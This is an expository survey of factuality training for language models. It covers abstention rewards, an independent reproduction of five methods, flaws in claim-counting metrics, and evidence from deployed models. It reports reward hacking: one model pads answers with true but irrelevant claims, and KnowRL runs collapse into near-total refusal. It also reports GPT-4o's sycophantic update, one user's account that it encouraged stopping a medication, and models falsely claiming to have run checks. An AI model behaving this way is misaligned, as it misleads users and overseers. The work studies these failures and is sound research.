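Ren and colleagues also check the model's reasoning. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into claims and compares them with a knowledge base, and the supported share, between 0 and 1, is added to the reward. Another point of reward depends on the format. The claim check lowers the confidence the model needs for answering to have a higher expected reward than refusing. If half the claims in the reasoning behind an answer are supported, and a refusal comes with no claims and so scores zero on this check, the threshold falls from 67% to 50%.

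They tested two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard, short factual questions. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Training | Wrong | Declined | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Full reward | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| Full reward, without the claim check | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| Claim check and format only | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
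| Full reward, but −1 for declining | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |
| TruthRL | 61.0% | 37.7% | 1.3% |

Ren and colleagues report the first two rows as a 20.3% reduction in the rate of wrong answers. The rate did fall, but refusals rose by the same amount, and the model answered five of the 300 questions correctly both before and after training. A refusal is still better for someone who would have believed a wrong answer.

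This test also doesn't show that the model learned which questions to decline. It attempted about 239 questions before training and 178 afterward. If it had chosen the extra refusals at random, it would have kept between three and four of its five correct answers on average. It kept all five, which is slightly better, but the numbers are too small to rule out luck.

The result was slightly better on the Chinese version of the benchmark, where refusals rose from 25.7% to 35.0% and correct answers from 6.0% to 6.7%. The result was worse for the other model, Skywork-OR1-7B, when Ren and colleagues sampled five answers per question. Its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 59.5% to 40.2%, but its correct answers also fell, from 4.8% to 3.2%.

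Most of the change came from the reward for declining to answer, not from the claim check on the model's reasoning. Removing the claim check raised wrong answers by only three points on SimpleQA. On the Chinese benchmark, removing it lowered wrong answers by 17 points but also made correct answers rarer. A model trained with the claim check but no reward for the final answer was wrong more often than one rewarded only for format. The claim check did improve scores on two reasoning benchmarks, GPQA and AIME 2025, so it may have been useful for something other than avoiding false answers.

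When the model lost a point for declining to answer, just as it did for a wrong answer, its refusal rate rose early in training and then dropped as wrong answers increased. Ren and colleagues suggest that the penalty for mistakes first made the model cautious, and that it then learned to guess. Kang and colleagues' model had also learned to guess when the penalty for declining was the same as for a wrong answer.

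TruthRL's 50% threshold and the 67% threshold from Ren and colleagues led to similar results here. For a model that gets about 2% of its attempts right, declining is the better choice on nearly every question under either threshold. A useful comparison would need questions that the model has a roughly even chance of answering correctly.

### Rewarding correctness alone

Developers often train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems and reward only correct final answers. Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem shows how this could teach a model to guess. Suppose a model declines half of its training questions and gets 10% of its attempts right. At β = 0.2, each correct answer gets a weight of e^5, or about 148, while wrong answers and refusals get a weight of 1. If training optimizes the objective exactly, the model then declines only 6% of the time on those questions and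 gets 89% of them right, because it has learned their answers.

The model hasn't learned the answers to new questions. If it still declines 6% of the time and still gets a tenth of its attempts right, its share of wrong answers rises from 45% to 85%. The reward for a wrong answer was never higher than the reward for declining the same question. Wrong answers increase because the model carries over a habit of answering that was successful in training.

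*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found this pattern with mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. After reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, models became much less likely to decline the unanswerable ones. Adding a small share of unanswerable problems to the training data reversed much of this change.

Evidence from released models is broader but harder to interpret. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of ordinary and reasoning models on three hallucination benchmarks. The reasoning models gave markedly more false answers. Chen and colleagues found the same in long answers, where DeepSeek R1's precision was 10 points lower than DeepSeek V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points lower than Qwen 2.5 32B's.

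These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were trained to imitate text from DeepSeek R1, a form of SFT, and never received a correctness reward themselves. R1's and QwQ's answers also differed in other ways. QwQ made more supported claims than Qwen 2.5, an average of 27.3 compared with 21.9, but also many more unsupported ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

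Li and Ng offer a different explanation, based on how little a model learns from rare successes. If an answer is right with probability p and only correct answers earn a reward, most attempts provide no training signal. The spread of the signal relative to its average is

√((1 − p) / p)

which is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right 1% of the time. Training is then erratic, and the model has to keep trying varied answers in order to find one that succeeds. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never discovers a better one and so has no signal to change.

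This explains why training on very hard questions can fail, but less clearly why it would make a model's answers worse. Li and Ng assume that the model must keep exploring and infer that exploration produces more false statements. They also examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. Because they selected only questions that R1 got wrong, the sample doesn't show how often R1's reasoning contained such errors when its answer was right.

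Li and Ng's remedy is to score each sentence of the reasoning as well as the answer. A sentence scores 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither. Unlike FActScore, this distinguishes a false claim from one that the source doesn't mention. Training then encourages supported sentences and discourages contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer is right. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better mathematics scores for models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. But their reward for the final answer is still zero for both a refusal and a mistake, so the incentive to guess remains.

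### Telling the model what it knows

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, try to give the model the self-knowledge that abstention requires. They ask it each training question six times and check whether any answer is right and whether all six have the same meaning. This places the question in one of four states:

| | All six answers agree | The answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | Has the knowledge, honest | Has the knowledge, not honest |
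| None is right | Lacks the knowledge, honest | Lacks the knowledge, not honest |

The prompt includes a description of the state, and once training is done, a separate model predicts the state of new questions. "Honest" has an unusual meaning here, since a model that gives the same wrong birth year six times without indicating any doubt counts as honest.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plus an uncertainty term that can be 2, 1, −1 or −2. In the published formula, the uncertainty term depends only on the question's state, so it is the same for every answer to a given question and cancels out, as the shared term does in DPO. In theory, the best policy is the same as if only correctness were rewarded, and a refusal still earns nothing extra. In practice, Dong and colleagues train a reward model to predict the total, and the model's errors or the mechanics of training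 could still give the uncertainty term some effect.

Llama 3 8B had a reported precision of 74.3% on test questions from the training datasets and 68.0% on a different dataset. Precision here means the share of correct answers among questions the model knows, so it ignores mistakes on questions the model doesn't know. A second measure counts correct answers to known questions and refusals of unknown ones as a share of all questions. The model scored 45.7% and 34.0% on this measure, respectively.

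These figures also include help from a search step. After the trained model answers, another model reads three Wikipedia passages and can correct the answer, so the figures combine the effect of training on the reward with the effect of looking things up. Amatya and colleagues note that in the published results without the search step, reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points of precision on average over SFT.

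### Combining several imperfect scores

Every automatic score has flaws, but training on the cases where several scores agree might avoid some of them. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) tested this in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, using one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. A model wrote two similarly worded summaries of each text. One metric measured how close each summary was in meaning to the source, and another estimated whether the source implied the summary. Ye and colleagues kept a pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, then trained the model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

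If each metric picks the better summary 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%. The label is therefore right for about 84% of the pairs on which they agree, but the 42% of pairs on which they disagree are lost. In the experiment, the metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs, which could mean that they were more accurate than in this example or that they tended to make the same mistakes.

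Ye and colleagues tested the trained models with metrics they had not used in training. One of these, AlignScore, estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the source supports a summary.

| Model | News articles, before and after | Reddit posts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4 billion parameters) | 61.9 → 86.6 | 84.9 → 94.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 → 75.8 | 89.6 → 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 → 88.7 | 91.4 → 93.5 |
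| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (7 billion) | 82.5 → 83.2 | 89.1 → 90.9 |

Every score rose, but the large gains were in BART and GPT-J, which predate modern chat models. The newer models gained 0.7 to 2.6 points. Training on human preferences for summaries lowered AlignScore in all three models for which Ye and colleagues had results, by 11.8 points for BART and 1.2 for Llama. The raters had judged overall quality, not just accuracy.

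Filtering out disagreements between the metrics raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and way of generating pairs, and lowered it in the other five, mostly for the older models. This kind of filter removes only errors on which the metrics differ. If both metrics gave higher scores to summaries that copy phrases from the source, for example, the filter would keep those labels and the bias would remain.

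Factuality training made the summaries more accurate, but a version of ChatGPT that compared overall quality generally preferred the alternatives. It preferred summaries from before the factuality training in seven of eight comparisons, and summaries from models trained on human preferences in all three available comparisons. The reasons it gave were mainly that the summaries it preferred included details the factuality-trained models had left out, though those details might have been wrong.

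## Independent reproduction of factuality methods

In most of the factuality trials, the researchers who reported a gain had designed the method themselves. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the online training method of Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. No model or test set appears in all five original papers, so the published figures can't show which method works best. Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting. They then trained the same model with each method and gave every version the same tests.

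### Results in the original settings

None of the methods reproduced completely.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: gain in biography FActScore over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME: win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| *FactAlign*, retrained: change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| *KnowRL*, released model: accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
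| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| *FAITH*: gain in precision from reinforcement learning | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME's advantage in accuracy, but mainly because standard training made the model less accurate. Standard DPO lowered the biography score from 53.9 after standard SFT to 51.6, while FLAME finished at 54.2. The claim that FLAME achieves this accuracy without reducing helpfulness failed to reproduce. Amatya and colleagues had to replace the original reward models, which are not public, and the GPT-4 judge, which OpenAI has retired. The new judge gave standard SFT a win rate of 26.1%, close to the published 27.1%, so a harsher judge probably doesn't explain FLAME's low win rate, but the replacement reward models might.

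The *FactAlign* retraining left out the general preference data that the original had mixed in. *FactAlign* reported a slight loss without that data, so the two results agree. The model released with *FactAlign* did better. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than Llama 3 8B, and its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher.

*KnowRL*'s gain appears to reproduce when measured by accuracy on attempted questions, but the released model gave fewer correct answers overall. Before training, the model attempted 449 of 500 questions and got nine right (2.0%). The released model attempted 35 and got two right (5.7%). It declined 93% of the questions, far more than the 41% that Ren and colleagues had reported on a smaller sample, and the reason for this difference is unclear.

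### Five methods on one model

For the common comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They left the model's own weights unchanged and trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 requests for biographies, and the 253 other requests for information in Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore scored the long ones. The fourth column below shows a further score, which counts only claims that a language model judged relevant to the request.

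| Model | SimpleQA: right / declined | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: F1@20, relevant claims | Biographies: precision | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% / 81.2% | 41.6% | 0.325 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% / 85.1% | 42.4% | 0.324 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| *FactAlign* | 3.2% / 81.3% | 43.5% | 0.326 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| *KnowRL* | 3.2% / 82.2% | 40.3% | 0.291 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
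| FactGRPO | 5.2% / 41.4% | 23.1% | 0.342 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| *FAITH* | 4.9% / 0% | 17.0% | 0.036 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. With irrelevant claims removed, *FAITH*'s precision on biographies was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model, but its biographies were about three words long. FactGRPO raised F1@20 on biographies by 0.017. F1@20 uses a target of 20 claims, the median for an earlier set of answers. Adding the final FactGRPO run to that set raised the median to 23, and with that target the gain was no longer significant.

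Some of the losses were much larger. FactGRPO's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 15% to 53% because the model attempted many more questions and got most of them wrong. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's accuracy fell by 18 points and *FAITH*'s fell by 25.

The rewards did not cause these losses, because TruthfulQA accuracy was already 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for *FAITH* after SFT alone. For the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested at both stages, the later training changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points. Generating new answers during training instead of using a fixed set also made little difference.

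### True claims that don't answer the question

The main term of FactGRPO's reward is S/(1 + T), for an answer with S supported claims out of T. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten earns 9/11, or 0.82. If the model adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the reward rises to 19/21, or 0.90.

Adding a supported claim always raises this reward, since (S + 1)/(T + 2) is greater than S/(T + 1) whenever S is less than T + 1. The incentive to add such claims is strongest when the model knows little about the subject. With two supported claims out of ten, the reward is 0.18, and adding ten irrelevant but supported claims raises it to 0.57. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, too little to offset a gain of 0.39.

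When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the trained model replied that it was not sure it had any information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three well-known designers. This response scored 0.93, whereas a bare "I don't know" scores zero because it contains no claims. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model instead gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

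These examples come from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake. A second run with the full reward produced similar scores, and its reward also rose with the number of irrelevant claims in an answer.

Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their results clearly show that the reward can be exploited, but not that training taught the model to exploit it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers. The average fell from 1.4 such claims per biography in the untrained model to 1.1 in FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact the average rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4. The original experiment by Chen and colleagues is better evidence of exploitation, because precision and detail rose while the win rate fell.

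### Blanket refusals and three-word biographies

*KnowRL* gives a point for declining to answer, and adds or subtracts another depending on format. In four of the *KnowRL* runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of its training questions. Two of these runs used the settings in the released code, which has ten times the learning rate stated in the paper. The other two used the paper's settings but skipped its initial supervised fine-tuning stage. In a run with both the fine-tuning stage and the lower learning rate, the model declined only 0.2% of the time.

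That stable run earned an average reward of about −0.64, while a model that declined every question would earn at least zero, even if it always got the format wrong. The collapsed runs had learned to decline, which the reward favors for any model that is usually wrong. The SFT stage and lower learning rate seem to have kept the stable run from doing the same.

A bug in the code also removed the opening tag from the model's reasoning before the factuality check, which cut the number of facts extracted per answer from 11.8 to 5.3. Fixing the bug did not prevent the collapse.

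*FAITH* failed in the opposite way. In its original setting, the reproduced model almost never declined to answer, although a separate estimator classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown to it. The estimator's predictions were useful, since the model answered "known" questions correctly more than twice as often as "unknown" ones. But the published uncertainty bonus doesn't depend on the answer, so it didn't reward the model for acting on the prediction.

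*FAITH*'s SFT examples are short answers from question-answering datasets. After SFT on them, the model's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to three, and reinforcement learning did not lengthen them. If such a model described Yo-Yo Ma as an "American cellist" and the checker extracted one supported claim, precision would be 100% but F1@20 would be below 0.1.

Even the precision of such short answers depends on how answers with no checkable claims are scored. Amatya and colleagues gave them zero. When they excluded those answers instead, *FAITH*'s precision on Alpaca-Fact rose from 10% to 78%.

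### One model, four precision scores

Scores for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show how much the choice of evidence matters. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) also tested it on biographies, using passages retrieved from Wikipedia as evidence.

| Study | Evidence for each claim | Precision on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues | Web search results | 35.1% |
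| Chen and colleagues | Web search results | 25.9% |
| Amatya and colleagues | The subject's Wikipedia article | 14.0% |
| Jafari and colleagues | Passages retrieved from Wikipedia | 8.0% |

The studies used different sets of people and checking models, as well as different evidence. But the two scores from Amatya and colleagues come from the same checker and almost the same answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. Switching to Wikipedia also changed the ranking, and FactGRPO scored significantly higher on precision than the untrained model. The finding that no method improved precision on biographies, apart from *FAITH*'s artifact, therefore holds only for web evidence.

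The target number of claims, K, has a similar effect on F1@K. The same biographies from the untrained model scored 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. Jafari and colleagues object to basing K on the tested models' output, because how much an answer should contain depends on the question. They extract a list of facts from retrieved documents, rate each fact's importance and count how many the answer covers. This removes the arbitrary target but makes recall depend on which documents the search retrieves.

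Extracting claims is also unreliable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. It sometimes treated song titles as claims and counted near-duplicates separately. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that FActScore produces many incomplete facts when sentences rely on pronouns, because it splits answers one sentence at a time. Short answers don't require extraction, but they still need a judge. Regrading with another model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, although the large drops for FactGRPO and *FAITH* remained.

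### A human audit of 300 claims

Two members of Amatya's team labeled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the judgments about web support, or 0.50 on a scale that corrects for chance. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not actually claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time.

Most of its mistakes were in one direction. The annotators confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. If these rates applied to all the untrained model's biographies, about 57% of the claims would have support in the search results, not 35%:

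0.97 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.57

This estimate is rough because it relies on the claims that both people judged the same way, which were probably the easier ones. The relevance filter was also too strict. The annotators confirmed 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the measured amount of irrelevant material is probably too high.

### Errors that counting claims can miss

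Precision gives every claim the same weight. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested the consequences on 6,733 questions by having a language model remove or falsify the most important fact in each answer and leave the rest nearly unchanged. For example, one altered answer about Geronimo's tribe named the Sioux instead of the Apache.

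FActScore hardly changed when the key fact was missing, and fell by only about 5–7% when that fact was wrong. Responses to questions with a single correct answer averaged about 22 claims, so one false claim lowers precision by less than five points. Wanner and colleagues propose separate scores for the claims that matter most to the question, including one that flags a response if any of these claims is unsupported. A language model decides which claims matter, which adds another possible source of error.

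An answer can also mislead without containing a false claim. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a benchmark of such texts, made from television recaps and book summaries. Each claim is correct, but together the claims distort the story. For example, a recap might report a real argument and a real resignation in an order that suggests the wrong cause.

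These scores are easy to manipulate deliberately. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to repeat an obvious fact about the footballer Adil Rami in different words. The result said only that he was a professional player, part of a squad and a player in a league. Models trained to write obvious or repetitive text like this can exceed 80% precision while conveying almost nothing. *CORE* proposes removing claims that follow from one another and giving more weight to surprising ones. Each claim's weight is −log P, where P is its probability given only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person. Jiang and colleagues raised the risk of manipulation as a reason to doubt gains from training on FActScore. Tian and colleagues' human evaluation partly answers that doubt, because people also found far fewer errors after training.

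Factuality scores for summaries have similar flaws. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. For most of the specialized metrics they tested, this raised the score by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting real errors did. In one example, adding a sentence that asserted the summary matched the document raised AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76.

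This weakens the evidence from Ye and colleagues, who used AlignScore to show that combining imperfect metrics makes summaries more accurate. SummaC-Conv, one of their two training metrics, did not score summaries higher when Ramprasad and Wallace gave it corrected versions. Ye and colleagues' pairs of similarly worded summaries leave less room for such tricks, but AlignScore alone can't establish how much accuracy improved.

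Prompting a language model to judge the summaries was more robust, but it made more errors when the source contradicted what the model had learned in training. GPT-4o-mini scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases when the source was deliberately false, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

### Why the gains did not appear

The side-by-side comparison involved too little training to show that the methods don't work. Amatya and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model once per method, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They trained FactGRPO for 400 reinforcement learning steps, about a tenth of the original number. FLAME's main idea is to train a model on its own answers, but they trained Llama 3.1 on answers written by Llama 2 70B.

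The tests could also have missed small gains. For example, FactGRPO's reinforcement learning corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers and made 42 correct ones wrong. When about 80 answers change, the net gain has to be roughly 18 answers, or two percentage points, to be distinguishable from chance. The tests would have detected gains as large as the 20 points originally reported for FactGRPO, so these versions of the methods did not produce them.

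Two of the four researchers work for Factiverse, a fact-checking company that could benefit if training proved a poor substitute for checking. The team has released its code, data and trained models so others can test the result. It also reports findings that favor the methods, such as the improvement in *FactAlign*'s released model.

Weak or badly matched training explains more of the missing gains than reward hacking does, because reward hacking and over-optimization both require the reward to rise. FactGRPO's average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The model trained with FLAME scored lower on FLAME's reward than the untrained model did, and the model trained with KnowRL scored about the same as the untrained model on KnowRL's reward.

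The small number of reinforcement-learning steps cannot explain the whole shortfall in FactGRPO. Chen and colleagues gained an average of 10.9 points of precision from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. But Amatya and colleagues, using the SFT examples that Chen's group released, got 35.3% on biographies, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. Training small adapters instead of all the weights and the different test conditions may both have contributed.

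The *KnowRL* collapse is the clearest case of over-optimization, because the model earns more reward by refusing nearly every question but doesn't give more correct answers. The *FAITH* model writes short biographies because it learned to imitate short answers. This resembles overfitting only loosely, since writing biographies is unlike answering its training questions. Amatya and colleagues did not test any of the methods for overfitting in the strict sense, which would require comparing results on training questions with results on new questions of the same kind.

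A full-length FactGRPO run that trained all the weights could distinguish between the remaining explanations. If the number of relevant, supported claims rose along with the reward, the problem was the short run, but if only irrelevant claims increased, the problem was the reward itself.

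## Evidence from deployed models

Amatya and colleagues trained one small model with one method at a time. Companies train much larger models on several rewards at once, and hundreds of millions of people may use these models. Deployed models can therefore reveal failures and improvements that a small experiment would miss. The evidence comes from incidents, public leaderboards and system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with their models.

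### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company builds such updates by testing many small changes to post-training separately, then combining them in one model. The reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like them.

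The April update changed the use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of its users, and added newer data, among other changes. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because it can favor agreeable answers.

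Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 points above. The primary signal alone would discourage flattery, but if developers add the two signals with equal weight, the flattering answer comes out 0.1 points ahead. The combined score favors flattery whenever the thumbs signal has more than three-quarters of the primary signal's weight. Shapira and colleagues showed that training can enlarge even a small advantage. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

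OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the launch process included no test for it. The company released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

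The A/B test was a poor check on this update. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update's training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to get them should do well on such a test even if its answers are no better.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had, by OpenAI's account, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más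 corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, use training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and let users choose between personalities. In the second account, it added promises to test for sycophancy before each launch and to run a trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It had previously used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

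### What the rollback left unexplained

The rollback removed every change at once, including those to feedback, memory and data, so OpenAI could not tell from it which one was responsible. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to train a version with all the other changes but without that reward. OpenAI describes testing changes separately and then testing the complete update. If the changes caused sycophancy only in combination, as OpenAI suspects, the separate tests would not have predicted it.

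OpenAI's explanation also became more cautious. At first it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later it wrote that each of several changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. A news summary, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, attributes the problem to overtraining on thumbs ratings, a simpler and more definite explanation than OpenAI's second one.

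OpenAI says that the new system prompt mitigated much of the harm before the rollback, although the trained model hadn't changed. Someone outside the company who sees ChatGPT become more flattering therefore can't tell whether its training or its instructions have changed.

The episode is also stronger evidence about users' feedback than about hired annotators. The person who clicks thumbs-up usually wrote the question, and Shapira and colleagues expected the preference for agreement to be strongest in that situation. The GPT-4o case fits their conjecture but does not test it, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison of users' ratings and annotators' labels on the same answers.

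### A leaderboard entry tuned for human preference

The same month, Meta released its Llama 4 models. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second in Chatbot Arena's user voting, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This version, which Meta had described as "optimized for conversationality", was different from the one the public could download.

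LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules was not what it expected from developers. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to rank the public version and tightened its policies. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions of its models. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

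The public version did much worse, ranking below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AI News. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers in the released comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers prefer longer answers up to a point, so some of the experimental model's extra votes may have been for style.

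Overfitting is unlikely to explain the high rank, because the experimental model won votes on new questions from the public. Over-optimization is possible, but showing it would require evidence that the tuning made the answers worse in some other respect, such as accuracy, and the rankings measure only preference. Voters may also have had good reasons to like a more conversational model. Researchers could test the effect of style by looking only at votes between answers of similar length and formatting. The case shows that a version tuned for preference can rank differently on a leaderboard from the version people actually get.

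### o3 attempted more questions and made more errors

Factual errors attract less attention than flattery, but developers measure them more often. In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, with results for the earlier model o1 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI tested the models on SimpleQA and PersonQA, which asks for public facts about people.

| Test and result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
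|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| PersonQA: accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 but also gave more correct answers. OpenAI attributes both results to o3 making more claims overall, which fits the numbers. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, compared with 8% for o3, presumably because o1 often declined to answer. For every 100 questions, o3 therefore gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones.

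Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nothing, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47. If a wrong answer loses a point, o1 leads by 31 to 26. The two models tie when the penalty is about 0.7 points.

We would expect this pattern if training had rewarded correct answers without penalizing guesses, but the system card does not describe the reward in enough detail to confirm that it did. OpenAI says only that it trained these models with large-scale reinforcement learning and that the cause of the results needs more research. It attributes o4-mini's lower scores to the model's size, since smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI later started a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, to publish hallucination rates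 and other safety results between launches.

### Factuality and honesty in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI used a different test for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, removed identifying details, and had the new model answer instead. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the error a user had reported. The gains were largest when the models had little time to reason. The exact error rates appear only in a chart, and OpenAI warns that they are much higher than in ordinary use because the conversations are unusually difficult.

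This test is closer to everyday use than a set of trivia questions, but it may favor new models. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and their errors are unrelated. If users flag questions that the old model got wrong, the old model will probably repeat many of its mistakes on them, while the new model will get only 10% of them wrong. The new model will look far more accurate even though the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI similarly says it expects older models to do worse on its tests of harmful requests, because the prompts were designed to defeat those models. How much this affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how many of the flagged errors came from that model.

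Astra also reported its work more honestly than GPT-5.6 Sol. One test used a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention that it couldn't search. In coding tasks that OpenAI had selected to elicit false reports, such as claiming to have run a check that was never run, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Both tests omitted an instruction that OpenAI's products use to discourage such behavior, so they measure the effect of training better than what users see.

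OpenAI has also begun to correct for length in HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions. Longer answers can meet more of the grading criteria without being more useful, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 after the same correction, so longer answers do not explain Astra's lead.

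Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioral audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) adds that the model rarely refused harmless requests. The audit covers many behaviors, so a better overall result does not show how much sycophancy or factual accuracy changed.

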